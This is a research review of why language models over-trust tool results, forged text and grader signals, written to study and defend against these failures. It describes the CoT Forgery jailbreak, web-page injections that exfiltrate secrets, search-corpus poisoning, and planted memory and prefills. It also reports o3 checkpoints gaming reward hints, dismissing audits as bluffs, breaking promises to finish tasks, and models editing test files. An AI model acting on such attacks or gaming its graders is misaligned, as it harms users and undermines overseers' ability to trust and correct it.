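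The learned-weighting view can explain a shift in either direction, so comparisons of finished models do little to test it, especially when nobody outside the company knows what the tuning data contained. Experiments that change only the data, such as Kim and colleagues' experiment with biographies, are better evidence. Pandere and colleagues add some evidence about the mechanism from their study of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. Largely the same heads determined whether the model used context or memory before and after tuning, but their influence had changed. This suggests that tuning adjusted the balance within an existing mechanism rather than building a new one.

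### When good inputs weaken memory

In the worked example, p was fixed, but training with good inputs may also lower it. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models of five sizes on exam questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, and the researchers varied how many were on the same subject as the question. Models trained with more same-subject documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when there were no documents or when the documents supported a wrong answer. Because its own answers are worse, a model trained this way has more reason to defer to its inputs and is less able to answer correctly when they are false.

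Uzunoglu and colleagues think models over-rely on context when using it is easier than learning the task. They tested this by training very small models on artificial tasks with varying numbers of worked examples in the context. With more examples, the models came to depend on them for simple operations on bits and strings. This trend was weak for a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet and absent for arithmetic modulo 10. Reliable context may therefore produce over-reliance in some tasks but not others.

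Search agents offer a test closer to real use. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added paraphrased copies of a false claim to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, without removing the passage that had the right answer. With eight copies added, Qwen2.5-7B switched to the false answer on 61% of the questions it had previously got right. Search-R1, an agent that other researchers had trained from the same model with reinforcement learning, did so on 66%. The copies also cut Search-R1's searches from 2.49 per question to about 1.9, and copies of a true claim cut them by the same amount.

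Search-R1's training rewarded only an exact match with the reference answer, and its document collection contained no planted falsehoods. Yang, Zeng and Li argue that an agent trained this way does well by stopping at the first passage that states an answer. But the rate of deference was already 61% before reinforcement learning, which added only about five points, so most of the deference must come from earlier training or from something else.

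### Putting failures into training

If models defer because their inputs were almost always right in training, the remedy is to train them on some inputs that are wrong, including forged ones. Longpre and colleagues trained a model on edited passages for the opposite purpose, to make it follow them. Kim and colleagues shifted their model's preference in either direction with a short extra round of training, changing only the share of contradictions in the data. Some developers already add bad inputs on purpose. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes ZeroSearch, a training method in which a language model stands in for the search engine and returns noisier results as training proceeds.

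The worked example shows why including bad inputs in training is not enough by itself. If 30% of the tool's returns in training are false and nothing distinguishes them from the true ones, the best policy is to ignore the tool and accept 80% accuracy. To get closer to 93.9%, the model needs some way to tell which returns are false.

With this in mind, Yang, Zeng and Li altered the document collection used in training in five ways, each with a known right response. Three of the changes added paraphrases of the original passage, copies of a false claim, or copies of the true claim, and left the right answer the same. The other two rewrote the original passage so that the right answer changed, or removed it so that the agent should decline to answer. The true and false copies differed only in the answer, so an agent couldn't use their style or number to tell which were true. To do well, it had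 to keep searching until it found the original passage. After this training, eight false copies overturned only 29% to 31% of previously correct answers.

### Why rewarding accuracy may not be enough

An experiment by Yang and colleagues, who ran the 14-model study, suggests that models can learn to defer even when some of their training inputs are wrong. They trained three models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and gave them both correct and corrupted search results. The rate at which the models adopted plausible errors rose from 68.8% to 71.3% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 67.2% to 68.1% in Gemma-4-31B, and fell from 83.1% to 80.6% in Qwen3-30B. These changes are small, but if over-reliance came only from a lack of failures in training, the rate should have fallen clearly in all three models.

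A reward for accuracy gives a model little reason to doubt a return unless it can find the right answer some other way. If it can't, it scores zero whether it repeats a false return or admits that it doesn't know, and it earns the reward by deferring whenever the return is correct. Bad returns also seem to have been detectable, since probes on the same three models' activations could distinguish correct from corrupted returns almost perfectly in arithmetic tasks.

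Supporters of this view can reply that the reward was wrong. Yang, Zeng and Li's reward is 1 for a right answer backed by the original passage, 0 for declining to answer a question that has an answer, and −λ for a wrong answer. If the agent has found the passage and its answer is right with probability c, answering earns c − λ(1 − c) on average, which is better than declining only when c > λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the agent should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Under exact-match scoring, λ is 0 and any guess is worth making. When Yang, Zeng and Li trained Qwen2.5-7B with that scoring, it declined to answer between 3% and 14% of the questions whose evidence they had removed, down from 47%.

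The learning algorithm can undo the effect of choosing the penalty λ carefully. Yang, Zeng and Li used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question and normally divides the differences in reward by their spread. If the attempts include only wrong answers and refusals, the division cancels λ, so a tiny penalty pushes the model towards refusing as strongly as a large one. With λ at only 0.1, the model soon refused to answer 61% to 79% of questions that had an answer, so the researchers left out the division.

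Another option is to reward a model for knowing when it is likely to be wrong. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small model answering alone with versions trained to use tools. Training with search raised its average confidence in wrong answers from 87.9% to 94.8% on one set of factual questions, while training with a code interpreter lowered it from 96.8% to 86.8% on a set of mathematics problems. They then trained search agents with a reward for both accuracy and confidence that matched it, which reduced calibration error by up to 68% while accuracy stayed competitive. But this training would reduce over-reliance only if low confidence also changed how the model used a search result. A model could learn to report low confidence in a false result and still give it as the answer.

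## Second view: models misjudge who is speaking

On the learned-weighting view, a model correctly identifies a search result but gives it too much weight. Ye and colleagues think the error happens earlier, when the model identifies the source. They argue that the model relies more on a text's style than on its role tag, so text that imitates a trusted source gains that source's authority. They call this role confusion.

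A model might resist a command hidden in a web page because it identifies the command as part of the page, or because the wording resembles attacks in its training data. Ye and colleagues think models depend mostly on recognising familiar attacks, since human testers and adaptive attacks still succeed almost every time against models with near-perfect scores on standard tests.

### Measuring which role a model assigns

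At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. If the model distinguishes user text from tool text, the activations should differ between the two, and researchers can train a probe to detect the difference. But in ordinary conversations, user messages both have user tags and sound like a user, so researchers couldn't tell whether a probe trained on them had detected the tags or the style.

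Ye and colleagues therefore trained their role probes on text that sounds like none of the roles:

1. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text.
2. They wrapped each passage in the tags for five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool), which gave 1,250 sequences.
3. They ran the model on every sequence and recorded the activations of the passage's tokens, leaving out the tags themselves.
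4. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict from a token's activations which tags surrounded it.

For a token with activations h, the classifier computes a score w_r · h + b_r for each role r, where training sets the weights w_r and the constant b_r. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h + b_k).

The classifier's probability for the reasoning role is called the token's "CoTness" (CoT is short for chain of thought), and its probability for the user role is called the token's "Userness". The same passage appears under all five tags, so the classifier can't distinguish the roles by content, only by how the tags change the activations.

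The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation in which gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, gave advice on growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's answers. Without tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85% and its Userness was only 2%. The probes had learned only the effect of tags, yet they also responded to style. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model encodes "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" as the same thing.

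A larger test gave results similar to those from the single chat about tomatoes. The researchers placed user messages from 200 conversations inside tool tags, as in a typical attack on an agent, and ran four models on them. Average Userness across the models was 76% to 88%, compared with 84% to almost 100% with the correct tags, and the probability for the tool role never exceeded 20%. Style therefore affected the perceived role much more than the tags did.

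Position also affects which role the model perceives, at least in gpt-oss-20b. System messages normally come first, and the probes gave the earliest tokens of shuffled, untagged conversations a nearly 100% probability of belonging to the system role. When the researchers inserted a genuine, correctly tagged system message at the hundredth token, that probability was only 5%. This could help explain why models often fail to rank system instructions above user instructions. In 160 cases where the two conflicted, the ratio of the probes' system and user readings predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length. AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

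### Forged reasoning

Developers want a model to trust its own reasoning, so attackers can benefit from imitating that reasoning. In the attack that Ye and colleagues call CoT Forgery, a second language model receives a harmful request and samples of the target model's reasoning. It then writes a passage in the same style that concludes the request is allowed. The researchers add this passage to the request and send both to the target model as one user message. They try each request only once.

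Ye and colleagues tested 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models from 2025. Without the forged reasoning, the models complied with 0% to 4% of the requests. With it, two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and three GPT-5 models with 17% to 52%. The attack also worked on three models from other companies, GLM-4.6 (92%), Kimi-K2 (84%) and MiniMax-M2 (74%). Ye and colleagues expected later safety training to teach models to spot this particular attack.

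Forged reasoning also worked from inside a web page. In the test with the hidden command to steal a file of secrets, the command alone succeeded at most 2% of the time, except with gpt-oss-20b (26%). With forged reasoning added, it succeeded 56% to 70% of the time. In one transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands on the page. The agent first noted that it must not upload secrets, but it uploaded them after reading the forged reasoning.

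The forgeries' success depended much more on their style than on the quality of their arguments. The researchers replaced the plausible justifications with absurd ones, in which permission depended on something irrelevant, such as the user's clothes or the time of day. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for the plausible ones. But when the researchers had a language model rewrite each forgery in ordinary prose while keeping its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

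A finer test on gpt-oss-20b measured elements of style separately. Turning clipped fragments into full sentences cut the success rate from 61% to 26%. Replacing one characteristic two-word phrase cut it to 42%, while changing the pronouns lowered it only to 58%. The main test reported a rate of over 80% for the same model, compared with the 61% starting rate here, so the size of each drop is more informative than the rates themselves.

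The learned-weighting view can accommodate these results. In training, text that sounded like the model's reasoning nearly always was its reasoning, and it carried the right tag. A model could do equally well by relying on the tag or the style, and style would then be a shortcut of the kind Geirhos and colleagues describe. On this reading, good inputs taught the model to trust its reasoning, but without mismatched examples it learned a poor way of recognising that reasoning. But the two views recommend different remedies, because adding false search results to the training data would not teach a model which text is its own.

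### Does role confusion cause attacks to succeed?

The probes predict which attacks will work, as they should if role confusion drives them. On average, forged reasoning had a CoTness of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the rewritten versions. Ye and colleagues sorted 626 attempts, half of them rewritten, into groups by CoTness. The attack succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest.

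To test ordinary attacks on agents, the researchers kept the command to upload secrets fixed and varied the text around it with 212 wrappers. Some wrappers were plain statements that the command came from the user, some copied the message formats of other models, and some had nothing to do with roles. In 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Userness still predicted success after the researchers accounted for the role declared in each wrapper. In their regression, a 10-point rise in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

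A measurement can predict an outcome without causing it. A thermometer can show who is ill, but cooling the thermometer won't cure them. Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), made this comparison on the forum LessWrong. He repeated the main experiments with gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card and found the same pattern. He then tried to change the role reading directly without changing the text.

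He began with steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations. Steering along the CoTness direction changed the probe's reading but hardly changed how often 16 harmful requests succeeded. Steering along a direction built specifically to separate compliance from refusal also did little, so his method was evidently too weak for the first result to count against the causal claim.

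He then copied the activations of a rewritten forgery into a run with the original forgery, and the success rate fell from 75% to 25%. But a random change of the same size lowered it just as much. He leaned towards the thermometer explanation because about 95% of the difference between the activations of original and rewritten forgeries lay outside the directions that the probe reads, and because CoTness stopped predicting success when he compared only forgeries in the same style. He tested only 16 requests on one model, so neither observation is conclusive.

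One of the paper's authors replied that the probe directions are measurements taken downstream of the model's role judgement, not the cause, and that the team's own steering results had not been robust. He based the causal claim on the experiment with wrappers, because the command is the same throughout and the model's later compliance can't affect an earlier reading. He argued that any hidden cause of both the reading and the compliance would have to follow the real tags, respond to false declarations and influence compliance. He thought anything that did all this would be the model's judgement of the role, or a part of it. He conceded that the experiment with rewritten forgeries is harder to interpret, because rewriting changes many things at once.

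The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the wrappers affect compliance only through the role the model assigns. Some of the wrappers with the lowest Userness presented the command as part of a tool call or an old chat, which could also make the command look as if it had already been carried out. The declared role also still helped somewhat to predict success after Userness was added to the regression. Either Userness is an imprecise measure of the role judgement, or the wrappers also affect compliance in some other way.

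Steering worked better in *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026). The role direction again predicted successful attacks on gpt-oss-20b, and changing it changed how often that model obeyed injected commands. Changing it did not have this effect on Qwen3-30B. Role confusion, as these probes measure it, may therefore help cause successful attacks in some models and only correlate with them in others.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared role probes with four other internal signals on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They used the probes' reading for the system role instead of Userness. This reading separated successful attacks from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma. It separated failed attacks less well, at 0.63 and 0.76, as role confusion predicts. But a signal that measures how far the model's attention has moved away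 from the user's task did better on successful attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89.

The probes also don't establish Ye and colleagues' claim that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model. They measure activations only along the directions that tags produce in neutral text, so information about the true source could survive elsewhere. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained probes on prompts designed to rule out clues from individual words. After several layers, these probes reliably distinguished instruction tokens from data tokens, even in conventional models.

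In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they presented the same command either as a request to carry out or as a note to summarise. Probes on Qwen-2.5-7B distinguished the two uses with an AUROC of 0.92, even on prompts that reversed the training data's link between quotation marks and use. All these prompts were user messages, so the probes detected what the user wanted done with the text, which is not quite the same as who wrote it.

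Yu and colleagues also tested at which layers this distinction affects the model's actions. They paired prompts that called for a weather tool with prompts that called for a calculator, then swapped the part of the activations that lies along the role direction between the two prompts in each pair. In layers 18 to 22, this changed the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of 100 pairs, while swapping the rest of the activations changed it in 4% to 7%. In layers 8 to 16, swapping the role part never changed the choice. A distinction can therefore be readable in layers where editing it doesn't change what the model does. Because the prompts differed in which tool they needed rather than in who was speaking, the test shows that the role direction can influence the choice of tool, but it doesn't show that mistaken roles cause successful attacks.

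Role confusion is also a better explanation for why models obey planted instructions than for why they believe false claims. A false search result can mislead a model that has correctly identified it as a search result. Models must also distinguish between channels to some extent, since Yang and colleagues found that the same false number misled them far less often in a user's message than in a tool return. Ye and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that confused roles could affect belief if the enthusiasm of a product page carried over into the model's own tone and led it to recommend the product.

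### Altered reasoning, earlier answers and memory

Forged reasoning reaches the model through a user message or a web page. Someone with more access can edit the model's own turn. Safety researchers do this routinely, by changing a chain of thought or writing the opening of a reply (a prefill) and letting the model continue. Their tests show whether a model can recognise its own words when the tags also label the inserted text as the model's.

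Open reasoning models mostly cannot tell whether someone has changed their chains of thought. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the chains of thought of four models, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.2, and asked the models whether anyone had changed them. Even when the prompt warned of possible changes, accuracy was usually only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. Without the warning, it was no better than chance. When the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning, most results on two sets of exam questions were still not significantly better than guessing.

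The models also spotted changes to another model's reasoning about as well as changes to their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that any skill they have is a general ability to notice odd reasoning. When told that a step had changed and asked to find it, the models found an irrelevant inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but a paraphrased or missing one less than 10% of the time. If a model has no special way to recognise its own thoughts, it should accept a competent imitation as its own, as happened in Ye and colleagues' attack.

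Some commercial models do better. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between harmless options, such as independent and blockbuster games, and kept the questions each model answered consistently. They then planted text that argued for the other option, placing it in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or in an earlier turn. When asked afterwards whether everything on its side of the conversation was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 detected the planted text in 9% to 35% of cases and never raised a false alarm. With the most helpful prompts, it detected 95% of the changes to its reasoning. Outsiders can't write in a closed model's real chain of thought, so the planted "reasoning" for Claude was visible text marked as thinking.

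The lack of false alarms matters because, as *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) points out, models tend to say yes when asked whether they noticed something. The benchmark instead alters a model's answer and checks whether the model reacts without being prompted. Such reactions seem rare. When Wang and colleagues replaced earlier replies in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement, and they seldom did.

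Models sometimes noticed a change without resisting it, or resisted it without identifying it. When Wang and colleagues wrote the opening of Opus 4.5's answer, the model identified the text as foreign but still went along with it in 28% of cases. When they altered its reasoning, it returned to its usual choice without identifying the change in 25% of cases. Rephrasing the planted reasoning with another model made the Claude models more likely to detect it but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. That depended on whether the text contradicted the model's usual preference.

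This seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that style determined whether a model followed forged reasoning, but the two studies put the text in different places, which may explain the difference. Ye and colleagues put their forgeries in a user's message, so only the style suggested that the reasoning was the model's. Wang and colleagues' text was in the model's own turn, where the tag and position suggested it was the model's regardless of style. The stakes were also different, since Wang and colleagues' text concerned a preference for one kind of game rather than a safety rule.

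The clues that models use to recognise their own work can be superficial. In one set of transcripts, the testing software left hidden formatting marks in replies written by GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 cited the marks as a reason for its verdict, and its answers changed when the researchers removed them. Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded.

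Attackers can exploit stored memory in a similar way. Some assistants save notes and retrieve them in later conversations, so a note that an attacker planted last week can return as part of the assistant's own record. Yu and colleagues studied retrieved memory along with other channels. They could still read the distinction between instruction and data from the activations after removing the part that identified the channel. But a direction in the activations that reduced attacks in one channel worked poorly in another, so a defence tuned on tool results may not protect memory.

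### Building the source into the representation

Ye and colleagues argue that if a model can't distinguish forged reasoning from its own, training it to distrust forgeries would also make it distrust its own reasoning. That reasoning would then be less useful, and less reliable as an explanation of what the model does next. Similarly, wrapping untrusted text in mock tool calls can help only to the extent that the model responds to the tags. Ye and colleagues want models whose internal representations distinguish the roles.

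The most direct way to help a model tell who is speaking is to mark every token with its source before the model starts processing it. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a conventional model uses the same embedding for a word wherever it appears. An earlier design, ISE, adds a learned set of numbers to each token's embedding according to the token's role. ASIDE, designed by Zverev and colleagues, instead rotates the embeddings of all data tokens by 90 degrees, splitting each embedding into pairs of numbers and turning every pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The rotation adds no numbers for the model to learn, and it preserves the distances between the embeddings it rotates. The surrounding software decides which tokens count as data, so an attacker cannot undo the rotation by writing in a different style.

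Zverev and colleagues built conventional, ISE and ASIDE versions of six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They trained them all on the same 51,800 ordinary examples of instructions, none of which contained attacks. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data, and gave a high score to models that followed it only when it was among the instructions. The ASIDE versions scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher than the conventional ones and were about as useful. The table shows the average attack success rate for instructions hidden in data.

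| Test | Conventional | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks of familiar kinds | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, attacks of unfamiliar kinds | 45% | 36% |

ISE did about as badly as the conventional design, and Zverev and colleagues have a likely explanation. In both ISE and ASIDE, a probe could separate instructions from data perfectly at the start, but in ISE the distinction faded to roughly the conventional level in later layers. They also checked that the rotation itself caused ASIDE's improvement. When they gave the injected tokens in an ASIDE model the embeddings of instructions, the model followed the injection almost twice as often. This is better evidence of cause than the role probes offer, because the researchers changed the source marker without changing the words. It shows that the marker matters in models trained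 to use one, but we can learn little from it about why conventional models fail.

These averages combine very different results. The success rate of the familiar StruQ attacks fell from 47% to 8% on Qwen3-8B but stayed at about 44% on Llama 2 7B. The tests used single exchanges and fixed sets of attacks, with no attackers who adapted to the design. ASIDE also distinguishes only two kinds of text. Forged reasoning in a user's message would get the same embeddings as an instruction, so stopping it would require a separate marker for the model's own reasoning. Zverev and colleagues think further rotations could provide more levels but have not tried them.

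Russinovich's CounterSteer works on models that have already been trained. For each model, he compares activations from cases where it followed an injected instruction with those from cases where it resisted, and finds a direction that separates them. The software then subtracts that direction from the activations at every token of every tool result, without trying to detect attacks. Across five open models, this cut attack success rates from 21–100% to 0–17%, and the models kept 93–100% of their normal performance on harmless tasks. An adaptive attacker's success rate fell from 67% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B.

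CounterSteer was much less effective against attacks that change a detail of a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment, but not the agent's choice of tool. A search for better attack wording got past it in 13 of 18 such cases. Russinovich found that the model's decision became readable only as it wrote the altered detail, which was too late for an edit to the tool result. Agents often have to take such details from the documents they read, so confusion about who is speaking may not be the main problem here.

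Any such change may also have limits. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that use the same embeddings for instructions and data and do not enforce a separation between them. Part of the argument is that untrusted text can influence the model's decisions through attention. ASIDE changes the embeddings but leaves attention shared. The proof concerns only perfect prevention, so it is compatible with the large reductions that Zverev and colleagues and Russinovich measured. The paper compares prompt injection to buffer overflows, software flaws that let input data overwrite a program's memory. Programmers contained those flaws with decades of layered defences and, eventually, languages designed to prevent them.

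## Third view: reinforcement learning teaches models to follow signs of the grade

Ye and colleagues say that a model follows forged reasoning because it misidentifies the speaker. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describe what they call reward-seeking, which can arise without this mistake. They argue that reinforcement learning teaches a model to seek what its grader rewards, so information about the grader can outweigh what the user or developer asked for.

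Suppose that following the instructions earns the reward on 990 of 1,000 training tasks, and that the grader rewards something else on the other 10, perhaps because its tests contain errors. A model that always follows the grader earns the reward on all 1,000. Training therefore favours following the grader, and the advantage comes entirely from the 10 tasks where the grader is wrong. With a flawless grader, both models would earn the same reward on every task, so training could not favour the one that follows instructions. The first view's arithmetic of deference applies here too, because no input in training is more reliable than an accurate sign of the grade.

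### An instruction against a reward hint

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple test of this idea. The user asks for an even number, but a line of metadata in the prompt indicates that odd numbers earn the reward. The "gaming rate" is the share of cases in which the model follows the hint and outputs an odd number.

The test compares three versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Two are checkpoints, or copies saved during training, from early and late in a long stretch of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more capable, before any safety training. The third is the released model, which had safety training. The gaming rate rose from the early checkpoint to the late one, then fell in the released model. The wording of the instructions strongly affected the rates, but the late checkpoint gamed the most under every wording.

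The model responded to what the reward field meant, not just to its presence. The researchers renamed the field to test whether the model was using the hint because it was so conspicuous that it seemed intended for use. Over the course of training, the model increasingly pursued a high value when the field was called "score" or "grade", but not when it had a name such as "cost" or "loss".

They also made the hint harder to read by writing it in Brainfuck, a programming language with only eight symbols. The late checkpoint decoded the hint by reasoning alone and then acted on it.

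Prohibitions did not stop the behaviour either. The researchers stated in the prompt that exploiting the hint would be misaligned, then forbade it in increasingly emphatic terms, but the late checkpoint still exploited it some of the time. They also stated what percentage of responses would be checked for compliance with the user's instructions, and the model sometimes followed the hint even when a check was almost certain. Finally, they warned that a human would read the reasoning behind any response that broke the instructions. The late checkpoint often reasoned its way to the conclusion that this was a bluff, for example because the dataset was too large for anyone to review.

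The post warns that these results show only which side the model tended to favor when a prompt contradicted itself. The model may not have believed the statements about audits and reviews. It considered nearly every plausible interpretation of the prompt, often several times, before answering.

### Reasoning about the grader

In March 2026, OpenAI described a broader change in how o3 reasoned during the same training. It uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the situation described in the task. For example, a model that cannot complete a coding task as specified might reason about whether hidden tests will detect its workaround. Such reasoning counts as metagaming even if it is wrong about how the model is being graded.

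During the training, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In a test that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming became more common while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. OpenAI has seen similar increases in more recent training runs.

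Safety training had very different effects on different tests:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task that cannot be completed | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Pressure to falsify logs | 54.9% | 2.7% |

On the log test, the rate of misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may only have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI has not yet been able to tell which. On the questions where a high score blocks deployment, the rate of misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

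Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent Codex and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

Metagaming doesn't establish reward-seeking, because a model can think about its grader and then ignore those thoughts. It can also act on a belief about the grader without writing that belief down. To test whether such beliefs matter, researchers have to change them and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

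### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic document fine-tuning to give models beliefs about the grader's preferences. This method trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks written as though some claim were true. The model then treats the claim as background knowledge, and nothing in the prompt reveals the experiment. If the prompt stated the preferences instead, the model might not believe the statement, or might recognise it as a test and respond to what it thinks the tester wants.

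Suppose the documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python. If the model then writes more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments. Their solution, contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning, sets the grader against someone else:

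1. They train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops.
2. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The gap is R₁ − R₂, where R₁ is the rate of comprehensions in the first copy and R₂ is the rate in the second. It would be 100 percentage points for a model that always sided with the grader, −100 for one that always sided with users, and zero for one that ignored both. The documents describe only what the grader and the users want, not how a model behaves, so the model has no example to copy.

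The researchers repeated this for two other style choices: single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. They also put the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership and with an invented European law, which they expected to have little influence. For most comparisons they converted the rates to log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

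To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to favour the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly identified the favoured party in all three. For example, the version trained to favour the grader had a gap of 81 points when the grader and the user had conflicting preferences about comprehensions. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to favour the user leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. The method could still overstate the grader's influence relative to the user's, but a constant bias would not explain a change between checkpoints.

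### What the o3 checkpoints did

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capability training, none of which had received safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but uneven on some others. The gap between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little, so the training did more than make the model more responsive to anyone's preferences.

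Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted editing tool, but it can't complete the work without it. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

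| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished about doubled the odds that the early checkpoint would break a promise, and multiplied them by about 68 for the late one. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that unit tests would decide its grade, made the promise and broke it.

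The late checkpoint had already broken promises at a rate of about 87% before the fine-tuning, so the documents didn't teach it to do so. In the experiment, leadership's demand for honesty barely restrained it when it believed that the grader would reward finishing the task, but it mostly kept its promises when it believed that the grader would reward honesty. A second test, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies reports, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

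Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack, meaning to earn the reward by exploiting flaws in the grading. Both models had learned to edit the files containing the tests that their code was supposed to pass. The average gap in the grader's favour, measured using list comprehensions, rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward-hacking version, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood's researchers had separately noticed that the gpt-oss model learned to reward-hack more strongly. The synthetic documents contained no mention of editing test files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that specific behaviour.

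The reward-hacking comparison is better controlled than the o3 results, since it compares the same model with and without a particular kind of training. But that training rewarded cheating far more consistently than a developer would want. The o3 results come from more realistic training, but from only one run, and they do not give rates for the released model.

More frequent recall of the documents might also explain the rise in o3. The late checkpoint mentioned their contents more often in its reasoning, and a model that recalls a claim more often will act on it more often. Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations of this sort, including longer reasoning and better absorption of the documents, and concluded that none accounts for the increase. The models' recollections were also almost entirely about the grader, although the documents gave the other party equal space. This suggests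 that the grader had become especially important to them.

Højmark and colleagues cite related signs that Anthropic found inside its own models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Steering Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

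### Could an attacker pose as the grader?

If models follow signs of the grade, an attacker might forge those signs. Most attackers can't fine-tune the model they are attacking, so they would have to put the forgery in its context. The toy environment suggests that this could work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of it in which a user asked the late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata seemed to reveal a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

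Attackers might also use files. In one coding test, an o3 checkpoint found a grading script in its working folder and added irrelevant code because the script checked for it. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints searched for such material in roughly a quarter to a third of samples. An attacker who can add files to a software project could include a fake grading script, though the researchers did not test this.

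An appendix to the main paper by Højmark and colleagues gives the most systematic evidence on claims made in the prompt. They told models, in a short statement added to simple Python tasks, that the grader rewarded one coding style and another party preferred the opposite. They then swapped the two preferences. The table shows how much the models favoured the grader's preference over the other party's when the statement was in the user's message.

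| Model | Grader against users | Grader against OpenAI's leadership |
|---|---|---|
| o3, early checkpoint | 56 points | 50 points |
| o3, late checkpoint | 69 points | 48 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 points | 5 points |

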